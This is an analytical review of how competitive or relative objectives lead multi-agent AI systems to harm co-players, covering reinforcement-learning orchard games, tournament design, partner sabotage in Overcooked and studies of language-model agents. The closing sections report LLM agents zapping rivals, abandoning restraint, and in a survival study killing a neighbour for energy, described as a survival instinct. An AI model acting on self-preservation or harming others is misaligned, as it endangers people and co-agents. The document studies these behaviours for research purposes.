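Let every agent pick $h$ apples per step, which is as fast as it can walk. As in the earlier model, an attempt at removal takes $c$ steps, succeeds with probability $q$ and puts the victim out for $N$ steps. The attacker gives up $ch$ apples. The victim loses $qNh$ on average, which lowers the co-players' average by $qNh/(n-1)$. The attack pays when

$$\frac{kqN}{n-1}>c.$$

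At $k=1$, this is the condition a selfish agent faces in a scarce orchard. With that $k$ and the earlier numbers ($q=0.5$, $N=25$, $c=5$), the left side is 12.5 for two agents, so the attack is worthwhile even though it brings in no apples. For eleven agents the left side falls to 1.25, which is too low to justify the attack. With two agents, attacking is worthwhile for any $k$ above 0.4, and each additional agent raises that threshold by 0.4.

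The duels from the earlier model show what happens when agents are rewarded or selected for outdoing others. The figures are for two agents over 1,000 steps, with $h=1$ and more apples than the two can pick.

| | Agent's apples | Rival's apples | Agent's relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both peaceful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Only the agent attacks | 714 | 286 | about +430 |
| Only the rival attacks | 286 | 714 | about −430 |
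| Both attack | 395 | 395 | 0 |

This is the same Stag Hunt as before if payoffs are counted in apples, but if an agent is scored on its payoff relative to its rival's, it does better by attacking no matter what its rival does. When both attack, each loses about 600 apples and neither gets ahead.

In a scarce orchard, by contrast, the relative objective changes nothing. If the agents between them pick every apple that grows, their total is a fixed number $A$, and the objective becomes

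$$U_i=\left(1+\frac{k}{n-1}\right)R_i-\frac{kA}{n-1}.$$

For any positive $k$, this is highest when $R_i$ is highest, because one agent's gain is already the others' loss. A competitive agent therefore has the same goal as a selfish one. So relative payoff makes the most difference where selfish agents have the least reason to fight.

It also matters in the commons game, where agents do harm by eating. If eating an apple costs the group $m$ future apples and all $n$ agents share the loss equally, it changes the agent's objective by

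$$1-(1-k)\frac{m}{n}.$$

At $k=1$ the future loss cancels out, because the average co-player loses as much as the agent does. In the earlier example, the last apple in a patch was worth 100 future apples to a group of twelve. A selfish agent should leave that apple if the others will too, but an agent with $k$ above 0.88 should eat it.

Larger groups reduce the influence of $k$ in both cases. Competitive agents stop attacking because an attack on one victim hardly changes the average of a large group. But in a large commons, selfish agents overharvest anyway because each agent bears so little of the loss.

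### Competing for places

Selection can favour agents that harm others even if each agent is rewarded only for its own score. For example, a designer might train ten agents on their own apples alone, keep the five with the highest totals and replace the rest with copies of them. The agent in sixth place has 40 apples and the agent in fifth has 42. If the sixth agent makes an attack that loses it 1 apple and the fifth agent 5, it moves into fifth place with 39 apples to the other's 37 and is kept.

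The attack lowered the attacker's own reward, so its learning discourages further attacks. But some agents will attack anyway because of a random mutation or a quirk of training, and the designer will copy them more often than if selection depended only on how many apples they collected.

Ranking also affects which rivals are worth attacking. The agent in sixth place gains nothing by taking 5 apples from a leader with 80. It also gains nothing by spreading the same damage over all nine rivals, since each would lose only about half an apple. If the designer instead kept every agent with at least 35 apples, however many there were, no agent would gain a place by lowering another's score.

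In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that if developers keep whichever agent scores highest, training might produce agents that value harming others for its own sake, because harming others is a direct proxy for success. They recommend selecting on absolute performance instead. They don't test this argument with an experiment, and they say they are very unsure how training choices would shape the goals of a misaligned system. Selecting on absolute scores also wouldn't remove every reason to attack, since in an orchard where apples are scarce, an agent can pick more by knocking out its rival.

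Tournaments have the same problem. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a prisoner's dilemma contest in which players can sometimes make an opponent lose 100 points, undetected and at no loss to themselves. A player rewarded for each point it scores has no reason to do this, but one that wants to finish first always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

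Oesterheld solves this by splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against members of the other group and is ranked within its own, so it never plays anyone it is ranked against. The drawback is that each entrant faces only about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of how good it is.

Oesterheld also expects the incentive to shrink as tournaments grow, because a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants can realistically win and they can recognise each other, a match between them is effectively zero-sum, no matter how many others take part.

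### Spite in small populations

Biologists studied this problem first. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a rare mutant with a different strategy can't do better. The standard definition assumes an infinite population whose members meet in pairs. Schaffer (1988) extended it to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, and found that a stable player is "spiteful", meaning it acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This effect is stronger in smaller populations.

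The reason is the same as in the orchard. If a mutant gives up $c$ points to make another animal lose $L$, the average of the other $n-1$ falls by $L/(n-1)$, so the mutant pulls ahead of them when $L/(n-1)>c$. In an infinite population, the victim's loss doesn't change the average, so the mutant only falls behind. Patel and colleagues derived the same inequality for harm they call selfish. The harm can be selfish even though the attacker ends up with fewer points, because the attacker has more descendants.

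Selection for outdoing others might also explain overly large territories. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, discusses Verner's suggestion that animals may defend more land than is best for them because doing so shuts others out of limited resources.

### Firms that copy the winner

In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) found a similar effect in markets. A fixed number of firms each choose how much to produce. They copy whichever firm did best and occasionally try a random amount. In the long run they all produce as if their own output had no effect on the price, which economists call the Walrasian outcome.

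Here is an invented market with two firms. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 13 minus total output.

| Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 5 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 4 | 15 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 2 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

Two firms that each maximise their own profit would stay at 4 units each. If they instead copy whichever firm earned more, they can end up at 6 units each, where neither makes a profit. When one firm tries 5 units, its profit drops from 16 to 15, but its rival's drops to 12, so the rival copies it. The same thing happens when one tries 6. A firm that then cut back to 5 would earn 5, but its rival would earn 6, so it would return to 6.

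The two firms in this market judge a strategy by how it did compared with the alternatives in use, and neither wants to hurt anyone. Extra output does well in that comparison because the lower price hurts both firms. Eating an apple in the commons game also does well when judged this way.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends the proof to a wider class of games, including one in which players divide their effort between a common-pool resource and an outside activity. Imitators in this game keep adding effort to the resource until it returns no more per unit than the outside activity, so they earn no more than they would without the resource. One player's experiment is enough to start this process. In a market, customers benefit from the low price, but here there are no customers to benefit.

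In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that even the slightest difference in the firms' costs breaks the theoretical result. Any outcome where all firms choose the same output can then occur some of the time. They looked for this fragility in laboratory markets but didn't find it, and the Walrasian outcome was still a good predictor.

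### How competitive were the agents in the experiments?

Psychologists call a person's preferred split of reward between self and others a social value orientation, and often express it as an angle. At 0° people care only about their own reward, at 45° equally about both, and at 90° only about others'. A negative angle means that they are competitive and prefer others to get less. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, build the angle $\theta$ into an agent's reward:

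$$\hat r_i=r_i\cos\theta+\bar r_{-i}\sin\theta,$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the co-players. Dividing by $\cos\theta$ gives the objective from the start of this section, with $k=-\tan\theta$. An agent that maximises relative payoff has an angle of −45°.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* brought these angles into reinforcement learning but tested only 0° to 90°, so none of its agents were competitive. Within that range, caring about others reduced the harm from depletion. In HarvestPatch, populations at 90° had an average collective return of 1,553, compared with 588 at 0°. In a mixed population, agents with higher angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch.

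Populations at 45° did little better than selfish ones, with a return of 666. This is probably because the study's formula penalises agents for missing their target split, and a group in which everyone is equally poor meets a 45° target exactly.

Both of the study's games include the fining beam from Harvest. Selfish agents fined one another so often early in training that their returns were negative, then learned to stop. A competitive agent might keep fining. Each fine takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that imposes it. In a group of five, ignoring retaliation, this raises the agent's objective with $k$ when $50k/4>1$, which requires only $k>0.08$, an angle of about −5°. Unlike envy, this motive to fine a co-player persists after the agent's return has caught up with the co-player's.

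Madhushani and colleagues included a competitive agent with an angle of −15°, or $k\approx0.27$. They trained it alongside agents at 0°, 60° and 75° in three two-player games. In each game, agents collect tokens for cooperation or defection, then meet to settle their payoffs. Agents with different angles learned to collect clearly different mixes of tokens, and those with high angles cooperated more.

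But an angle of −15° is too mild to show much about competition, because it doesn't change which move is the better reply in any of the three games. In the Chicken game, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2 and the defector gets 5, while mutual defection gives both nothing. For a competitive agent, cooperating with a defector is therefore worth $2-5k$, which stays above zero until $k$ reaches 0.4, at about −22°. In the Stag Hunt, an agent has a reason to desert a willing partner only if $k$ exceeds 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents already defect.

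The same team also trained five agents in Externality Mushrooms, one of them with an angle of −15°. Agents with low or negative angles ate the red mushrooms, and even the orange ones, which make the eater lose 0.1 points and destroy red mushrooms.

Eating orange mushrooms looks like spite, but the arithmetic makes me doubt it. If each of the five agents would have eaten a fifth of the destroyed mushrooms, the eater loses as much as the average co-player, so eating an orange mushroom can be worthwhile only if $k$ is above 1. At $k=0.27$, it is worthwhile only if the eater would have got less than about 6% of the destroyed mushrooms. The eater also has to stand still for 15 steps afterwards. Agents may have eaten some of the orange mushrooms by mistake because their training was imperfect.

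Neither study, then, put a strongly competitive agent in a game with a cheap weapon, which is where the objective should matter most.

### Foragers that evolve without a reward

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let a population of up to 1,000 agents evolve in a commons. The environment is a grid of 400 by 200 cells that runs for a million steps without a reset. As in the commons game, food grows back next to other food, though a little also appears at random.

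The agents receive no reward and have no weapon. Each loses 0.025 units of energy per step and gains 1 from each piece of food, up to a maximum of 3. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough produces an offspring, without having to outscore any other agent. The offspring's neural network is a slightly altered copy of its parent's. An agent dies when it has been out of energy for too long or reaches a maximum age.

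Under these rules, agents lose little by holding back. One piece of food every 40 steps is enough to keep an agent's energy steady, and food eaten at full energy is wasted. Even so, the population collapsed in three of five runs.

The researchers tested 50 evolved agents, from a run in which the population survived, alone in small worlds. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful, and waited beside it while it spread. Most of the others were travellers that ate whatever they passed. When the researchers allowed reproduction in the test world and newcomers appeared, agents ate significantly more on average. After the initial rush, the group slowed down again and spread out.

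Some restraint can therefore evolve under a threshold. The experiment had no population selected by ranking, so it is unknown whether ranking would have eliminated that restraint. Kinship is another possible cause, because offspring appear beside their parents and an agent that spares food may be leaving it for its descendants. Hamon and colleagues suggest testing for this.

### Training an agent to make its partner fail

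Researchers sometimes reward an agent when its partner fails, to expose weaknesses in how the partner plays. This works well in zero-sum games, but *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how it goes wrong in cooperative games, where both partners receive the same reward.

One of the methods they examined, adversarial diversity, trains a set of policies that should each solve a task in a different way. Every policy earns credit for scoring well with a copy of itself and loses credit for scoring well with the others. With two policies and the weight that the team used in its own version, the first policy maximises

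$$U(\pi_1,\pi_1)-0.25\,U(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

In a small kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, the policies scored 240 when paired with their own copies and 1.25 when paired with each other. The low score came from sabotage rather than incompatible ways of cooking. An agent paired with the other policy stood in front of the plate dispenser so that its partner couldn't finish a dish, but it cooked normally with its own copy. By the formula above, this sabotage gains the agent almost 60 points.

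CoMeDi, a method that other researchers designed to prevent this, led to the same blocking. Lauffer and colleagues then added a square to a coin-collecting game that takes 0.1 points from both players for every step that either stands on it. CoMeDi agents learned to use the square against unfamiliar partners. An adversary whose only objective was to minimise its partner's return reduced every partner's score to zero just by refusing to collect coins.

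The remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy its partner could play. In the following game from the paper, the victim picks a row and the adversary picks a column, and the victim's payoff is listed first.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary whose only goal is to hurt the victim always plays E, and the victim can do nothing about it. The constraint rules out E because it is never the adversary's best reply, since C is better against A and D is better against B. The adversary can still hold the victim to zero by answering A with D, but the victim can learn something from that because B would have earned it 2.

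To apply this to neural networks, the researchers train the adversary purely on its own reward, in a separate copy of the game, with a partner called a manipulator. Only the manipulator has the hostile objective. It predicts how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step, and plays so that the adversary learns to cooperate well with the manipulator but develops habits that hurt the real victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

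With manipulators, the two kitchen policies scored 240 both with each other and with their own copies. The hostile objective could still expose real weaknesses. One agent that had trained only with itself scored 240 that way, but 4.6 with an adversary that walked anticlockwise round the kitchen. The agent had learned to expect clockwise traffic, so the two got stuck facing each other.

The method's learning signal is noisy, and adding manipulators made adversarial diversity about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the trained policies are best responses.

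The constraint also doesn't prevent harm that benefits the agent causing it. In Chicken, the adversary makes the aggressive move with or without the constraint, because that is the best reply to a cautious opponent. Gathering would probably be similar even with plenty of apples. In the duels above, fighting is the better reply to an aggressor, so a policy of shooting on sight could count as a reasonable response to some opponent.

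## How do agents fare against unfamiliar co-players who exploit them?

Whether an agent gains by shooting on sight depends on which opponents it meets. In the earlier duels with moderately scarce apples ($s=1.2$), where a double hit removes both agents, an attacker collects 714 apples against a peaceful rival, 114 more than it would get by not attacking. Against a rival that shoots back, it collects 263, which is 23 fewer than it would get by ignoring the shots and picking apples. Attacking is therefore the better policy only if fewer than about five in six rivals shoot back. A rival that flees is harder to hit, and one that guards a patch may get the first shot at any agent that enters.

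Trained agents' scores also depend on their co-players in Chicken in the Matrix, one of Melting Pot's games. Eight players collect tokens for an aggressive move (hawk) or a yielding one (dove), then meet in pairs. A hawk earns 5 against a dove and nothing against another hawk. In the first Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues used V-MPO to train agents to maximize their own reward, then tested them with different co-players. One trained agent placed with seven doves scored 76.7. Two trained agents averaged 24.6 when placed with six co-players that start playing hawk once a partner has played hawk against them, and five averaged 8.4 when placed with three hawks. Retaliation may not explain the whole difference, since a lone trained agent also has more doves to itself.

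### Melting Pot's test

Agents adapt to the co-players they train with, so high returns in training may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Melting Pot measures how well returns carry over in environments such as Commons Harvest: Open, the orchard without walls.

The researchers first train a population of agents on the substrate. In 2021, they trained sixteen agents on a sixteen-player orchard for a billion steps, without exposing them to the co-players used in the test. The researchers then freeze the agents' networks, although an agent can still remember what has happened in the current episode.

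Next, the designers fill some of the sixteen places with agents drawn at random from the trained population, and the rest with bots from a "background population". Because the draw is random, the trained agents can't rely on a fixed division of labour. In one scenario, fourteen trained agents share the orchard with two bots that often zap others and harvest unsustainably. Designers usually train such bots by rewarding them for a chosen event, such as zapping.

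The score is the average return of the $m$ agents under test, which the paper calls the focal population:

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\text{focal}}R_i.$$

The scores exclude the bots' returns. To compare games, the researchers rescale the scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent usually moves at random, and the best is often trained directly on the test scenario.

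When the trained agents fill fourteen of the sixteen places, they are residents and largely determine the state of the orchard. This tests whether their way of sharing it holds up when the other two players are unfamiliar bots. In a visitor scenario, most of the players are bots. On the Closed map, for example, four trained agents have to cope with whatever twelve zappers do.

Being in the majority also changes how harm affects the score. The average rises when a visitor takes an apple from a bot, but stays the same when one resident takes an apple from another.

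### Restraint beside zappers

The table gives apples per trained agent on the open map, again from one training run of each kind.

| Training | No bots | 2 zappers | 6 zappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, own reward | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| A3C, group reward | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, group reward | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
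| V-MPO, group reward | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random play | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Agents trained on the group's reward did well among themselves, but their harvest fell by 63% to 68% when two of the sixteen players were zappers. Selfish agents lost nothing, because they strip the orchard early whether or not zappers are there.

Leibo and colleagues explain similar results in two other games by saying that agents trained on a shared reward learn only cooperative strategies, which defectors can then exploit. This explanation fits the orchard too. The designers' intended solution is to harvest sustainably and zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch, but an agent whose co-players all show restraint has little reason to learn to zap.

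Exploited restraint can't fully explain the losses, though. Agents that moved at random also lost two thirds of their harvest to two zappers, and they weren't sparing apples on purpose. Time-outs and faster competitors hurt any agent that harvests slowly.

The group-trained agents collected at least as much as the selfish ones when playing with two zappers, but less when playing with six. If scores change at a steady rate between two and six zappers, the selfish agents start to collect more at about two zappers for A3C, four for OPRE and five for V-MPO.

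An exploited cooperator can also do better than a defector. In one Clean Up scenario, four trained agents share the river with three bots that never clean it. V-MPO agents trained on the group's reward scored 28.4 points each, down from 188.6. But all the selfish agents scored zero, as did an agent trained directly on this scenario, because nobody cleaned the river, so no apples grew.

On the Closed map, selfish agents lost little to zappers. V-MPO agents trained on their own reward averaged 96.8 apples with two zappers, 91.4 with six, and 81.2 when four of them visited twelve zappers. Those trained on the group's reward averaged 26.0, 16.3 and 4.7 in the same settings. The selfish agents had learned to shoot intruders, and this skill also worked against unfamiliar players.

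An agent can even benefit from hostile co-players if it has trained against them. In Territory: Rooms, one trained agent visits eight aggressive bots. Agents from the six trained populations scored between 4 and 27 points. An agent trained directly on the scenario scored 273, more than any population scored among its own members. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the aggressors often fight each other, so a visitor can claim the territory of eliminated players after a battle.

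Across the whole suite, agents trained on the group's reward did worse on average than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation.

### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a 2023 public contest to build better agents. The organisers chose four substrates: Clean Up, Territory: Rooms, Allelopathic Harvest and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Contestants could practise on 22 scenarios, and the final used 51 new ones. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best published baseline.

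The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the winning entry, which used no learning and followed a separate set of hand-written rules for each game. In Territory: Rooms, each agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. The agents infer that a neighbour is a bot if it doesn't follow this sequence. From step 70 the agents break through walls to take unclaimed sections and sections claimed by bots. They treat every square that a bot could hit as an obstacle, move in during the delay after a bot has fired, and retreat when injured.

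These rules make attacking more advantageous. Staying out of range reduces the risk of retaliation, and the opening sequence lets the agents tell teammates from targets. Because removal is permanent in this game, a successful attack also benefits the attacker for a long time.

Another leading team wrote rules that make an agent more aggressive as the episode goes on. The agent paints its own room until step 35, then watches from the centre. If a neighbour paints over its walls, it paints over the neighbour's, and if a wall is broken, it waits there to shoot whoever comes through. From step 100 it claims unoccupied walls next door, and from step 200 it invades the room above if most of the walls there are unclaimed.

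Teams that trained their agents had to make sure the agents met co-players they had reason to punish. One team rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for zapping anyone who planted another colour. After some training among themselves, the agents all planted red, which left nobody to zap for a reward, and they forgot the value of zapping. The team then trained them alongside agents that acted at random and so kept planting other colours.

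Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams, especially those that used hand-written rules, often left the bots with low returns. In one video, two of a team's agents kill the only bot nearby and then share the territory.

The scoring rule rewards residents for removing a bot and taking its room, because the bot's loss doesn't affect the score. Suppose eight residents and one bot start with a room each. If the residents remove the bot and divide its room without destroying any walls, their average rises by an eighth. In two of the four practice scenarios for this game, the bots did nothing, so taking their rooms carried no risk of retaliation. The organisers concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare, and Trivedi and colleagues recommend tracking the bots' returns in future.

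In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the abilities behind the scores. They used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, to estimate how likely each entry was to meet each demand. They also estimated a base rate, which is how well an entry does when a demand is absent. The top entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed.

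That inference is plausible, but it follows partly from how their model is constructed. The model predicts a score by multiplying seven factors, one per demand, and uses the base rate as the factor for each absent demand. With no demands present, a base rate of 0.9 gives a predicted score of only $0.9^7\approx0.48$. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so an entry with a high average will tend to get a high base rate. The videos and the bots' low returns are more direct evidence.

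### Agents that answer exploitation

The 2021 results suggest training agents to cooperate with cooperative co-players and to stop when a co-player exploits them. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, build this kind of response into the learning rule. The advantage of an action is how much more an agent can expect to earn from it than from its usual behaviour in that situation. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. With two agents, the new method replaces agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$ with

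$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far.

Suppose sparing an apple has an advantage of $-0.5$ for agent 1 and $+1$ for agent 2, and let $\beta\gamma=1$. If the sum is $+2$, the adjusted advantage is $-0.5+2=1.5$, so agent 1 learns to spare the apple. If the sum is $-2$, the adjusted advantage is $-2.5$, so agent 1 learns to take the apple. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

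With more players, the formula adds up the advantages of all co-players, so when one co-player harms an agent, the extra term gives that agent no particular reason to single out the culprit.

Duque and colleagues tested the method in the seven-player version of Commons Harvest: Open, with five trained agents and two bots that overharvest. On a scale where random play scores 0, their agents scored 1.78 in one scenario and 1.48 in the other, averaging 1.63. An agent trained directly on the test scenarios averaged 0.83, and the published baselines averaged between 0.52 and 0.94. Their own PPO agents averaged 0.94 when trained on their own reward and 0.39 when trained on the group's total.

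The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run probably did worse. The agents also trained in groups of five current copies and two earlier versions of themselves, which matches the five-to-two split in the test. The extra practice with less cooperative partners may explain part of the gain.

Agents with $\beta=1$ scored highest against the bots. They guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and ate with moderate restraint. Guarding a bush gave them some of the security that walls provide on the Closed map. The most restrained agents, those with $\beta=2$, moved along set paths and ate only some of the apples on each bush. They achieved the highest collective return but scored lower against the bots than the $\beta=1$ agents. With $\beta=0.5$, most runs produced agents that ate apples as fast as possible.

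Later methods have the same goal but use other settings, so their results aren't comparable with the 1.63. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trains cooperators against an exploiter that keeps learning. It measures a free-rider's advantage, where a value near 1 means there is little to gain from free-riding. The advantage was 1.2 to 1.5 with cooperators trained this way, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for a baseline trained against a fixed adversary. Training against one adapting exploiter worked about as well as training against several.

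In those tests, which had six agents in total, a free-rider gained the most when it was the only one, because a group with more defectors has less cooperation to exploit. In the orchard, six zappers did more damage than two. These results are compatible because the first concerns the exploiter's gain and the second concerns its victims' losses.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models against a diverse set of co-players instead of using a special learning rule. These models can adapt to a co-player within an episode, which leaves them open to extortion because the co-player can steer what they learn. When both agents can extort each other, the pressure leads them to cooperate.

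*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two policies and a rule for switching between them. The agent never sees the other player's rewards, so it estimates them as what it would earn in the other's place. Its cooperative policy adds a multiple of this estimate to its own expected reward, and its defecting policy subtracts a multiple of it. The defecting policy therefore has the competitive objective $U_i$ from earlier, with $k$ as the multiple, except that it uses an estimate of the other player's rewards.

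A single agent that switched between the two policies got ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. Morri and colleagues used only two-player games because a defection then has only one possible culprit. In an orchard with seven players and a limited view, an agent would have to find out who was stripping the patch before it could respond.

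## Do language-model agents harm co-players under the same conditions?

A reinforcement learner that still shoots its rivals late in training probably does so because shooting has increased its reward. A language model has learned most of its behaviour before the game begins, from a huge amount of human writing and from further training in how to respond to people. In the experiments below, it reads a description of the game and chooses an action, and its network doesn't change during play. It may attack because stories about starving rivals often end in a fight, or hold its fire because its developers trained it to avoid violence, so its choice doesn't show which action would have earned it more reward.

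Researchers therefore need to know both how often agents attack and what the agents would have earned by acting differently. Few studies measure both.

### Current models in an orchard

OpenSocialJax, in which Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models, comes closest to the original commons game. Its apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, which determine how many points an apple gives and how fast its tree refills. Agents have to discover these values by eating, but they know from the prompt that a patch eaten bare won't recover during the trial. Five agents share the map for five trials of up to 400 steps. They can't talk to one another, but they carry a short list of lessons from one trial to the next. Each model played as a team of five copies in three orchards.

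No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial, even though the prompt had warned them. Most teams stripped their orchard early in every trial and didn't improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard productive for much longer and averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models.

Restraint explains only part of that lead. Each Claude agent collected about 16 apples, and agents running the other models collected about 14 each, estimated by dividing each model's return by its average points per apple. Claude also waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage, which earned it 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for the others.

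After the first trial, one Claude agent noted that it should never take the last three apples in a patch. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back didn't benefit them, and one wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". Those rivals were copies of the same model, so the agents had stopped relying on one another to hold back.

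Guo and colleagues also tested whether overharvesting raised an agent's own score. They used GPT-6-Luna for all five agents, told some to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about their own score, and left everything else unchanged. The self-interested agents scored higher regardless of how many co-players were told to care about the group, so both greed and fear were present. This result depends on how GPT-6-Luna behaves when told to care about others, and that behavior may not be the most effective way to cooperate.

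Claude Opus 5.5 lost its advantage in a mixed team with four other models. The orchard ran out as early as it did for the other models' own teams, and Claude's return fell to their level. Claude's agents wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others". They still picked apples at the best stage but no longer left any to regrow.

In the river-cleaning game, by contrast, Claude kept cleaning in the mixed team while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The payoffs suggest that cleaning could still have been in Claude's own interest, rather than altruistic. In GPT-6-Luna's teams, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a team where nobody cooperated, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. An agent that expects the others to clean too little can therefore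 gain by cleaning, even if the others gain more. It gets no such benefit from sparing apples when the others strip every patch.

### Attacks in the commons

Agents in OpenSocialJax's river game can't attack one another, since the beam affects only waste. In the orchard game, a zap sends its target back to a spawn point and freezes it for 12 steps, without changing anyone's points. According to its log, one GPT-6-Sol agent had fired at a co-player by step 10 of its first trial, and two others had hit it by step 40. In the mixed team, a Claude agent noted that it had zapped the agent doing most of the stripping "once or twice" without stopping it.

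Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents zapped, so it is unclear whether attacks increased as apples ran out or whether attackers earned more. The earlier model of a fixed supply suggests that attackers gained little. In a group of five, a 12-step freeze gives each of the other four the equivalent of three extra steps of harvesting. Even an agent that never misses gains from the freeze alone only if it takes less than three steps to aim, although the victim's walk back adds to the gain.

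In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) counted attacks among three agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest, with ten simulations per condition. A hit removed its target for five steps. Agents instructed to cooperate rarely attacked and collected the fewest apples. Agents with no assigned personality collected the most, followed by those instructed to be selfish.

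Mosquera and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the number of attacks. They suggest that the models equate cooperation with not attacking, even when attacking may be the only way to stop a co-player from stripping a tree. Agents in every condition were about equally likely to approach the last apple on a tree, so instructions to cooperate didn't make them spare it. The explanation fits the 2017 commons game, where time-outs gave apples a chance to grow back. But it is based on comparing five conditions whose prompts could have affected much besides the number of attacks, and the team didn't run a version without the beam.

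In another condition, the prompt told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish, and told Pedro to behave that way. The other two directed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. Each had two possible targets, so choosing at random would have produced about 50%. The agents clearly used the information, but the experimenters supplied it and didn't test whether agents would have attacked Pedro just as often if he had done nothing wrong.

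When two language-model agents shared a map with two reinforcement-learning bots that overharvest, the bots fired almost five times as often as the agents, but the agents' shots were more than twice as likely to hit. The bots often fired at nobody when they had no apples in view. This supports the earlier suspicion that trained learners can fire often partly because they have nothing else to do.

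### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) gave older models a far stronger reason to attack. Its world resembles Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents forage on a grid. Agents use energy at every step and die when they run out. The prompt lists the available actions, which include sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy, but sets no goal.

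In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still used 1 unit per step, so it would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour at once. The prompt mentioned no penalty for attacking and no chance of missing, and an agent could attack and move in the same step. There were also no other agents to share the gain. Attacking was clearly the better way to survive as long as possible, especially since the neighbour might attack first.

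| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gave energy to its neighbour in 83.3% of trials. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

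The right-hand column shows the results after adding one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." The energy rules stayed the same, so a change in the reward for attacking can't explain the change in GPT-4o's behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally have occurred because the two prompts resemble different kinds of text in the model's training data.

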